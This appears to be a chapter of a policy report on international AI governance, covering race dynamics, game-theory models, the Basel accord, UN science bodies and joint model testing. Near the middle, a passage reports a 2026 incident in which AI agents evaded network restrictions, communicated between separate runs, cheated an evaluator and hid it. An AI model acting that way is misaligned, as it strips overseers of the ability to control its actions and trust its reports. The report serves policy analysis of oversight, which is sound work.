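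*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition can have this effect even if every participant understands the danger. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

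Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. The price is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price:

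*s = μ / (en)*, or full safety if this exceeds 1.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5 with two teams, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so in this version halving enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. However, the model has only one winner and one finishing line, while real developers can still sell good products if they finish second.

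Anthropic's decision is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Its policy says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others rush ahead, "has not yet arisen". In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) says that it introduced its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Some of the reasons it gives for the change have less to do with competitors, such as doubt about whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds it had set. If Anthropic wanted more freedom, it also had an interest in saying that its rivals left it no choice.

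OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Companies can evidently exercise some restraint without a guarantee that others will do the same. The premise that they need such a guarantee is more convincing for long or expensive restraint, which is what more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had in mind when they signed a petition for an international framework. They wrote that no laboratory could step back alone under "intense competitive pressure".

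### A game with two states

Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether it is one depends on how much a state gains by racing alone. In the example below, two states each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The numbers are one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same ones.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
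|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, a state always does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other state restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the other state races. So both states race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained themselves.

If racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner would share in any disaster, the best choice depends on what the other state is likely to do. Let *p* be the probability that it restrains its developers. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3*p* is at least 1 + *p*, which means *p* is at least 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, both states restraining and both racing, because neither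 state would gain by changing course alone.

Assurance, meaning good grounds to believe that the other side will hold back, can end the race in one case but not the other. Suppose each state thinks the other is 40% likely to show restraint. If racing alone is worth 2, both race and get 1 each. Evidence that raised both estimates above 50% would let them switch to restraint and get 3 each, without any fines or new powers. If racing alone is worth 4, the same evidence would not stop them, because even a state that was certain of the other's restraint would gain by racing. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example through a penalty worth 2 on a state that races alone, which would reduce the 4 to 2 and turn the dilemma into an assurance game.

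The 50% figure depends on the payoffs chosen. If racing alone is worth *T*, and *T* is below 3, restraint is the better choice once *p* reaches 1/(4 − *T*). A state needs to be 67% confident at *T* = 2.5, but only 33% at *T* = 1. A penalty for cheating lowers *T*, so even one too small to stop cheating by itself can reduce the confidence that states need.

A strict national law that would be hard to repeal gives a rival state reason to raise its estimate of *p*. That could be enough to start mutual restraint in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the law would only reduce the payoff of the state that passed it from 1 to 0. People who want limits first and people who want institutions first may therefore disagree partly because they are assuming different games.

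Researchers disagree about which game best describes the choices states face. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant domain. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how harmful states think a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning. If they consider the relative harm low, both race, especially when they are almost level. If they consider it higher, they enter a "trust" game like the assurance game above, and if they consider it very high, each state pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

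Roussel and colleagues think the room for a joint pause is limited but growing, because experts and the public increasingly take the risk seriously. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that racing does not serve a state's own interest because it makes rivals more likely to race. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that players will race however large the possible catastrophe, because a state that waits risks coming second and would still suffer if its rival caused the disaster. On this account, fear of catastrophe is not enough to turn the first game into the second.

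### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a laboratory test of whether people cooperate to avoid a shared catastrophe. In the experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges to contribute.

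In one version, the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, they knew only the range it would fall in, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed. The average threshold was 150 in all five versions, and ten groups played each version.

| Threshold in chips | Result for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided catastrophe | 98% |
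| 145 to 155 | 4 were certain to avoid it, 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None avoided it, though 1 lowered the risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, about where the theory had predicted. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, a net saving of €0.95. With a range of 10 chips, holding it back makes catastrophe 10 percentage points more likely, at an expected cost of €1.50, so the player should buy the chip. With a range of 20 chips, the expected cost is only €0.75, so the player does better by letting others pay. The players are in an assurance game when the range is below 15.8 chips and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is above that.

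Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have the same effect. In an earlier paper by Barrett and Dannenberg, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups still cooperated when they did not know the size of the loss, as long as they knew where the threshold was. For AI, this would mean that governments' agreement on which level of capability is dangerous matters more than their agreement on how bad a disaster could be.

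Developers find it hard to say how dangerous their models are. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. If states face the same ambiguity, a capability threshold in an agreement may be too vague for anyone to feel that their own next step matters. It could still help, because according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

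Governments may behave differently from the students in Magdeburg, who all had the same resources and the same stake and could not gain a lead by crossing the threshold. A state that went past a dangerous level of AI capability might have a military or commercial advantage before anything went wrong, so it could be more tempted than the students were. But far fewer than ten states have frontier developers, and a small group may find it easier to watch each member. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold stays very uncertain, countries need to enforce cooperation themselves. They cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries outside the agreement.

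### Foreign developers

The third premise is mostly about jurisdiction. Like the EU, any state can regulate foreign companies that sell in its market but has no authority over a laboratory in a rival state. Kwon travelled from the United States to Sydney to answer questions, but OpenAI has an Australian team and many reasons to stay on good terms with the government. A developer with no business in Australia could have ignored the invitation.

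However, a state can sometimes change what a foreign company does without binding it, by controlling something the company needs. For example, American law can slow Chinese developers without their consent. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that withholding American models would also set those developers back.

This objection applies more to the speed of development than to its safety, since a slower laboratory is not necessarily more careful. Export restrictions also give China a reason to build its own chips, and the United States loses leverage as China succeeds. Few other states could try the method.

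### From shared rules to joint institutions

Even if the three premises are true, they do not quite establish the conclusion. In the assurance game, two states can both choose restraint without a treaty or joint body if each expects the other to do the same.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that such restraint can arise between competing companies without government. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to advance, from a pause to maximum speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, advances steadily but more slowly than the firms' maximum speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but once that firm is above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's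 does.

When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the assurance game. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable. Suppose the risk is constant above the threshold, and both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and 10% if they kept to the safe pace. Pacing lowers growth by 10 percentage points, so both firms are better off pacing if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

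If the danger is great enough, then, self-interest could lead firms to hold back without the joint institutions that the argument calls for. But a firm has to see what its rival is doing. When firms can hide new capabilities until release, one that cheats can build up a lead before anyone responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one. In the intermediate range, firms also can't be sure that their rivals expect restraint, and both may race simply because they always have.

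Armstrong and colleagues' model seems to contradict this, because more information makes disaster more likely. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% when neither team knows anyone's capability to 67% when both teams' capabilities are public. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting. A team in Armstrong's model that learns its rival is close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival breaks away, and can also slow down when it slows down. Information about a rival's strength may be harmful on its own, but evidence that the rival is holding back, which verification would provide, is more likely to help.

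States need reliable information about each other and a common expectation of restraint, but a joint institution is only one way to get both, so the conclusion should be weaker than the pessimists'. Doing without such an institution becomes much harder if a state would still gain by racing while others hold back, because somebody has to penalize states that race.

### The Brussels effect

One jurisdiction's rules have also sometimes spread worldwide. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply EU rules worldwide. Companies have to follow EU law to sell in the EU, and making one version of a product is often cheaper than making two. Customers in other countries then get the European version even though their governments never adopted the rule. Some governments later copy the law, partly because their exporters already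 comply with it.

Bradford argues that companies follow one jurisdiction's rules everywhere when that jurisdiction has a large market, the capacity to regulate and the will to set strict rules. The regulated activity must also be hard to move elsewhere, and companies must find it impractical or too expensive to follow different rules in different places. The EU has the market and, with the AI Act, strict rules, but its capacity to regulate is still growing.

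How easily a company can vary its practices by country depends on the rule. A developer trains a model once and then sells it in many countries, so one country's requirement to test the model or protect it from theft is likely to affect the others too. Developers can more easily vary filters, labels and release dates by country. In an extreme case, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in response to the American order because it had no practical way to apply the order selectively.

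Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, doubts that European influence is very deep. He names three conditions a regulator must meet for AI regulation to serve human rights. It needs *governance reach*, the practical ability to make and enforce rules over the main developers, including enough economic and political leverage to prevent evasion. It needs *technological power*, meaning that a substantial part of frontier development and computing infrastructure lies within its jurisdiction. It also needs a *commitment to rights* that does not give way to state or market interests.

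According to Risse, China has reach and considerable technological power but lacks a commitment to rights. The United States has most of the technology but has failed to turn it into governance. The EU is committed to rights, but most frontier models and the computers that train them are elsewhere. Risse says the Brussels effect works best when companies badly want to stay in the European market and officials can see what they are regulating. He considers European leverage over the training of the most powerful systems "partial at best".

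His third condition concerns the purpose of regulation, and a regulator could reach foreign developers without meeting it. The first two bear directly on the argument about national rules. A regulator with technological power can inspect a laboratory, while one with only a large market has to threaten to exclude the company, which works only if the company cares about access. As the limits of the AI Act showed, this threat is weakest for internal systems and for developers that stay out of the market.

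The Brussels effect also has a political limit, because it can give many countries the same rule without giving them any part in deciding it. When the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules, other countries whose citizens had expected to benefit had no vote. The effect can therefore produce useful common behaviour, but it adds little to the collective capacity of states. Risse calls for international commitments, such as mandatory reporting of serious AI failures modelled on aviation, rather than relying on the effect.

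### How American bank rules became an international standard

The Basel accord of 1988 is a better example for those who favor starting with national law, because in that case a domestic rule did lead to a joint one. The accord concerned bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up its debt payments, and the largest American banks turned out to have lent more to Latin America than their entire capital. Congress responded with the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, which required regulators to make banks hold adequate capital. The act also directed the Federal Reserve chairman and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

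American banks once complained, as AI companies do now, that looser rules abroad gave foreign competitors an advantage. Capital is expensive, so Japanese banks, which held less of it, could lend more cheaply. The central banks of the leading industrial countries had set up a committee of supervisors in Basel in 1974, but its members could not agree on a common minimum level of capital. In January 1987, American regulators and the Bank of England announced their own joint proposal. Every large international bank needed access to New York and London, so other countries preferred to negotiate rather than face an Anglo-American standard they had not helped to write.

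The Basel committee published a draft that December and the final accord in July 1988. By the end of 1992, internationally active banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full and required $8 million of capital, while a home mortgage counted at half its value. Japan won a concession that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The accord was not a treaty and had no legal force in a country until that country wrote it into its own rules, which more than 100 eventually did.

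The case is evidence against the claim that national rules never become shared ones, because a national law gave the United States a reason to seek an agreement, and a deal between two countries gave others a reason to join. It is weaker evidence against the need for joint institutions, because a committee of supervisors had by then existed for more than a decade. Without it, Japan and the others would have had nowhere obvious to bargain over the details.

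Some of the conditions that made Basel possible also exist for AI. The incidents of 2026 have partly discredited self-regulation, although so far they have cost far less than the debt crisis. A few jurisdictions control things that developers need, such as chips and leading models in the United States and a large market in the EU. Companies under strict rules have the same motive the American banks had to demand that their competitors face the same rules.

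Other conditions that helped countries agree on shared bank capital rules are missing for AI. The United States had a national law on bank capital before it sought partners, but it has no comparable federal law on frontier AI. California and New York have laws but cannot make treaties, and the EU has a law but few frontier developers. Bank supervisors also had one number that they could calculate from a bank's accounts, even if banks later found ways to make their assets look safer than they were. California's AI law also uses a number, training compute, but this measures the size of a training run and is weak evidence of whether the model is safe.

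The biggest difference from the banking case is that the threat of exclusion, which moved Japan, would be much weaker against China. Japanese banks needed access to New York and London, and Japan relied on the United States for its defence. Chinese developers have a huge home market, and their government regards dependence on American technology as a weakness to overcome. A deal between the United States and Britain or the EU could still set a standard for most of the companies that sell AI internationally, much as the 1987 proposal did for banks. To bring in China, the partners would have to offer something it wants.

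## Shared evidence and joint testing

AI regulators have no single figure like a bank's capital ratio, so they have to agree on how to measure what a model can do before they can apply a shared rule. Suppose several states agree that a model needs extra safeguards once it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. One government's testers allow three attempts at each task and measure 46%, while another's allow ten and measure 54%. The developer's home state prefers the lower result, which would require no extra safeguards, and its rivals prefer the higher one.

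Agreement on facts may also affect whether states want a rule at all. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation collapsed when players were too unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lay. Research that narrows disagreement about which AI capabilities are dangerous could make states more likely to cooperate.

But states may have good evidence and still change their behaviour little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the climate, published its first assessment in 1990, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since grown by more than half. Governments approved the panel's summaries but kept arguing about who should cut emissions and who should pay. In a prisoner's dilemma, two states race even though both know the payoffs exactly, because each does better by racing whatever the other does.

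### The International AI Safety Report

The "State of the Science" report promised at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio chairs a group of about 100 independent experts. About 30 governments and the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The British government pays for the secretariat, which is based in its AI Security Institute.

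The International AI Safety Report summarises research and recommends no policies. Kerry and colleagues quote the 2025 edition's finding that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate". That gives legislators a reason to want outside tests as well as developers' assurances.

The report may have influenced law even in countries that agree on little else. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion among policy specialists. Participants said that the report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and guide how risks are tracked there. The remarks were anonymous, so they are hard to check. Bengio confirmed to Time magazine that the United States, previously a backer of the report, had declined to support the 2026 edition.

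### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They must write one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they may add briefs on particular topics. The panel's work does not cover military AI.

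More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres proposed 40 of them, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

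The panel has no budget line of its own. The resolution directs the UN to support it from existing resources and invites voluntary donations, which must be public. According to a UN transcript, when a reporter pointed out that the UN was running out of money, Guterres replied that he had no doubt donors would come forward. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, list the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. They object that the panel has published neither the amounts nor its members' declarations of interest, though they stress that this is not evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the panel could do the same at little cost.

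Governments have less control over the UN's AI panel than over the IPCC, the climate science panel it is modelled on. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel works, and that richer countries refused. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summary line by line. The AI panel has to report every year, and its findings need no approval from the UN.

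The drawback of the AI panel's speed and independence is that no government has approved its findings, so any government can ignore a report without contradicting itself. A government that has approved a text line by line, by contrast, finds it awkward to dispute the text later. The panel's reports give states shared evidence, but states have not yet accepted them as agreed fact.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, included only findings on which members broadly agreed. The main problem the report identifies for policymakers is an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* reports that the panel also found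 that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Tucker and colleagues think the co-chairs smoothed over disagreements that readers should have seen. Their criticism has force because Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had separate leadership.

### The brief on loss of control

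On 21 September, two months after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the attack, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Its summary describes agents that got round network restrictions between May and July, communicated between runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

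The experts define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions for it in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had come together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

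The panel offers two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. A government that accepts the first reading would require better isolation of test environments. One that accepts the second would want rules on training, which are much more intrusive and which nobody yet knows how to write well. The panel makes no recommendations, so two governments could accept the whole brief and still pass different laws.

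### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments are supposed to discuss such choices. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary, but the meeting makes no binding decisions.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while the EU diplomatic service's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* reports over 170 countries and 4,200 people. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth. In the 1,500 written submissions made beforehand, governments ranked help with capacity-building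 first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

That difference limits what the Dialogue is likely to produce on safety standards. Many governments urgently need more computing power and trained people to use AI, and a forum of nearly all the world's states will reflect that. The Dialogue also may not last long. The General Assembly has scheduled only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must seek "common understandings" on priorities. States will then review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel.

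### The network's joint tests

The panel and the Dialogue leave model testing to national institutes. In November 2024, ten of these institutes formed an international network in San Francisco, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as do the current names of the British and American institutes. The network is based on a joint statement, not a treaty, so each member decides how much to take part.

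In its first eight months the network ran three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean experts led a pilot in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose trained parameters anyone can download (an "open-weight" model). They tested its academic knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make claims that a supplied text did not support. Small differences in method changed the scores, and so did the techniques used to make the model run more efficiently. Two institutes could therefore test slightly different versions of the model while believing they were testing the same one.

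Singapore led the next exercise, timed for the Paris summit in February 2025, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages that included Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Human reviewers and a language model judged the answers.

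The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, and they tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The automated judge was also less reliable in some languages than in others, which could account for part of an apparent gap between two languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* concludes that translators should adapt prompts to local culture and that human reviewers need clearer instructions. If the prompts were spread evenly over nine translated languages and five harms, each combination had about 130. With a pass rate near 50%, chance alone could move the result for each combination by eight or nine percentage points either way. A test of this size can reveal a large weakness in Telugu, but it can't rank languages with similar scores.

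The third exercise, in July 2025, had the same participants and covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Testers gave open and closed models tasks from public benchmarks and concentrated on the testing method rather than on ranking the models. Agents are harder to score than chatbots. If an agent does not complete a fraudulent payment, it may have refused, or it may have tried and failed to operate the payment tool. Only a refusal is a sign of safety, so testers have to read the record of the agent's actions to tell which happened.

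These exercises improved the methods that a shared rule would need, but they did not test whether the network could examine a dangerous model before its release. Two members, the American and British institutes, came closer on their own in late 2024, when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release with the companies' agreement. Each institute used some of its own tasks, so even these close allies' scores were not always comparable.

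### Budgets and staff

The institutes differ greatly in size. Britain's institute reports funding of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Canada's budget that year provided C$50 million over five years for its institute, and Australia set aside A$29.9 million in total for the one it opened in 2026. South Korea planned for about 30 staff, and the safety unit of the EU's AI Office has about 40.

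Britain's institute has roughly eight times the annual funding that Congress first gave its American counterpart, though these sums do not cover quite the same work and American security agencies also study AI under other budgets. The funding gap helps explain why Britain coordinates the network and leads its most technical tests. It also means that a change in British policy could weaken the network, the International AI Safety Report and much of the public testing of frontier models at once.

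### From a test to a standard

A test that several institutes trust becomes more useful if a standards body adopts it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) is an early proposal for how the institutes could help. It compares three groups of countries that might write safety standards together.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
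|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration, mostly US allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States, China and possibly the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the global standards committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The global committee in the last row belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private organisations made up of national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. A member proposes a standard, and if enough others support it and send experts, a working group writes a draft. The national bodies then vote on the draft over 12 weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more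 than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A final vote may follow. The process usually takes about three years, and members normally review a standard every five years.

A group that began writing a test for chatbots in 2023 and took three years would have finished after developers had started selling agents. A process this slow suits matters that change little, such as definitions or how a company should organise its risk management. ISO and IEC published a standard of the second kind, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023.

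Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN for most subjects and CENELEC for electrical ones. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and they have a joint committee on AI. Companies send experts to help draft standards, but the national bodies vote on them. To pass, a European standard needs at least 55% of the votes cast, and the countries voting for it must have at least 65% of the population of all those voting. Every EU member's standards body, including any that voted against the standard, must then publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

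European standards remain voluntary, but the AI Act gives them legal effect. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. A company that uses another method has to show that its method meets the law. International standards can also gain force through trade law. World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

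The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was one reason the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants counted the approval of their committee's first standard as a success of summer 2026. These standards are for high-risk systems, so developers of general-purpose models still rely on the Code of Practice.

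Events since 2024 have supported the paper's concern about speed more than its hope that the institutes would lead. The network has agreed on ways to measure models, but it has not set the safety thresholds that the paper suggested a group of allies could manage. Setting a threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the institutes have no mandate from their governments to decide that together. The American institute, which was meant to be a central member, is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third joint tests. In June 2026, an executive order gave it only a consultative role, through its parent agency, in the new federal scheme for early access to models.

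### Who grants access

All of these bodies depend on what developers let them see. The UN panel warned that existing safety tools often rely on limited test data that companies disclose (The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*). It also found that the companies building frontier models largely design the methods used to evaluate those models (Business Standard, *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*). Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel then used such evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Oweke adds that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

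The September brief has the same limitation. It draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, an independent research organisation that examines AI agents. METR could check OpenAI's account only against records that the company gave it. On the day the brief came out, Guterres urged frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM (2026). He had to ask because the panel cannot demand anything from them.

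Host governments also control access. Under the American executive order, developers may voluntarily give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not mention testing. A foreign institute has no right to this access or to what American officials learn from it.

The objection is weakest for open-weight models, which any institute with enough computing power can download and test. That is why the network could run its early exercises without asking a company for special access. But a developer can keep its most capable model closed, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests.

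National and regional laws can give regulators the power to test models without the developer's consent, which the network lacks. The EU's AI Office, for example, has this power over general-purpose models on the EU market. If it used methods from the joint tests, institutes in Japan or Kenya would know how to interpret the results, provided the EU was allowed to share them. Giving other countries usable evidence would therefore require both the EU's legal powers over developers and the network's common methods.

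### Testing by region

A different response is to spread testing across many more institutions. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, published after the Geneva meeting, proposes a federated network in which regional groups of institutes do their own work but contribute to shared international baselines. The groups would use the same incident categories and share methods, benchmarks and, where appropriate, data. For example, Africa could build on the Smart Africa AI Council and develop tests for its own languages and conditions.

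Each regional group might run two sets of tests. All groups would run the first set the same way so that their scores could be compared. The second would cover local problems, such as medical advice in Kiswahili or fraud on a payment system common in East Africa. If one group's scores on the common set differed from everyone else's, the others could rerun the test to find out whether the model or the testing method caused the difference. No single government could then shape the evidence by cutting one institute's budget or delaying one report. Kerry and colleagues make a similar case for redundancy in AI governance, arguing that if one part of a network fails, the others can carry on.

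Federation helps less in dealing with developers, because ten institutes without access to a closed model know no more about it than one. A regional group has more bargaining power than any single member, since a company that could ignore one small country might hesitate to refuse a whole region. But the group can use that power only if its members are willing to restrict a model when the developer refuses to let them test it, and many of them badly want to use the model.

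Europe has measured air pollution in this way since the 1970s. Acid rain crossed borders, and governments disputed whose power stations had caused it. Under a programme called EMEP, each country runs its own monitoring stations according to a common manual, and a centre in Norway compares the laboratories' results. Scientists used the data to calculate how much of each country's sulphur fell on its neighbours. Britain, a large source of sulphur pollution in other countries, still refused to join the 1985 protocol that required a 30% cut. It joined a 1994 protocol, in which governments used the shared data and models to negotiate a different target for each country.

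## How states make decisions that bind all of them

Britain could stay outside the 1985 sulphur protocol because a treaty binds only the states that join it. If every new AI safety standard needed its own treaty, a state with frontier developers could refuse each one. Some international bodies avoid this problem by having their members agree once on a procedure. Later decisions made under that procedure bind the members without a new signature.

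### What makes a decision binding

A joint decision by a group of states is binding if it legally obliges its members, including, in the strongest case, those that voted against it. One way to distinguish it from weaker acts is to look at what happens to a state that votes no and then does nothing.

A joint statement such as the Bletchley Declaration creates no legal duty, even for the states that signed it. Recommendations don't bind states either. The UN General Assembly could create a scientific panel on AI against the vote of the United States, because it may decide how the UN organises its own work, but it can't oblige the United States to act on the panel's findings.

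A treaty amendment usually binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification often requires a vote in the national parliament. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the following May the assembly of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adopted an amendment to the Chicago Convention against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. According to a note in ICAO's edition of the convention, the amendment came into force in October 1998 for the states that had ratified it. This took 14 years, even though few governments would have openly defended shooting at airliners.

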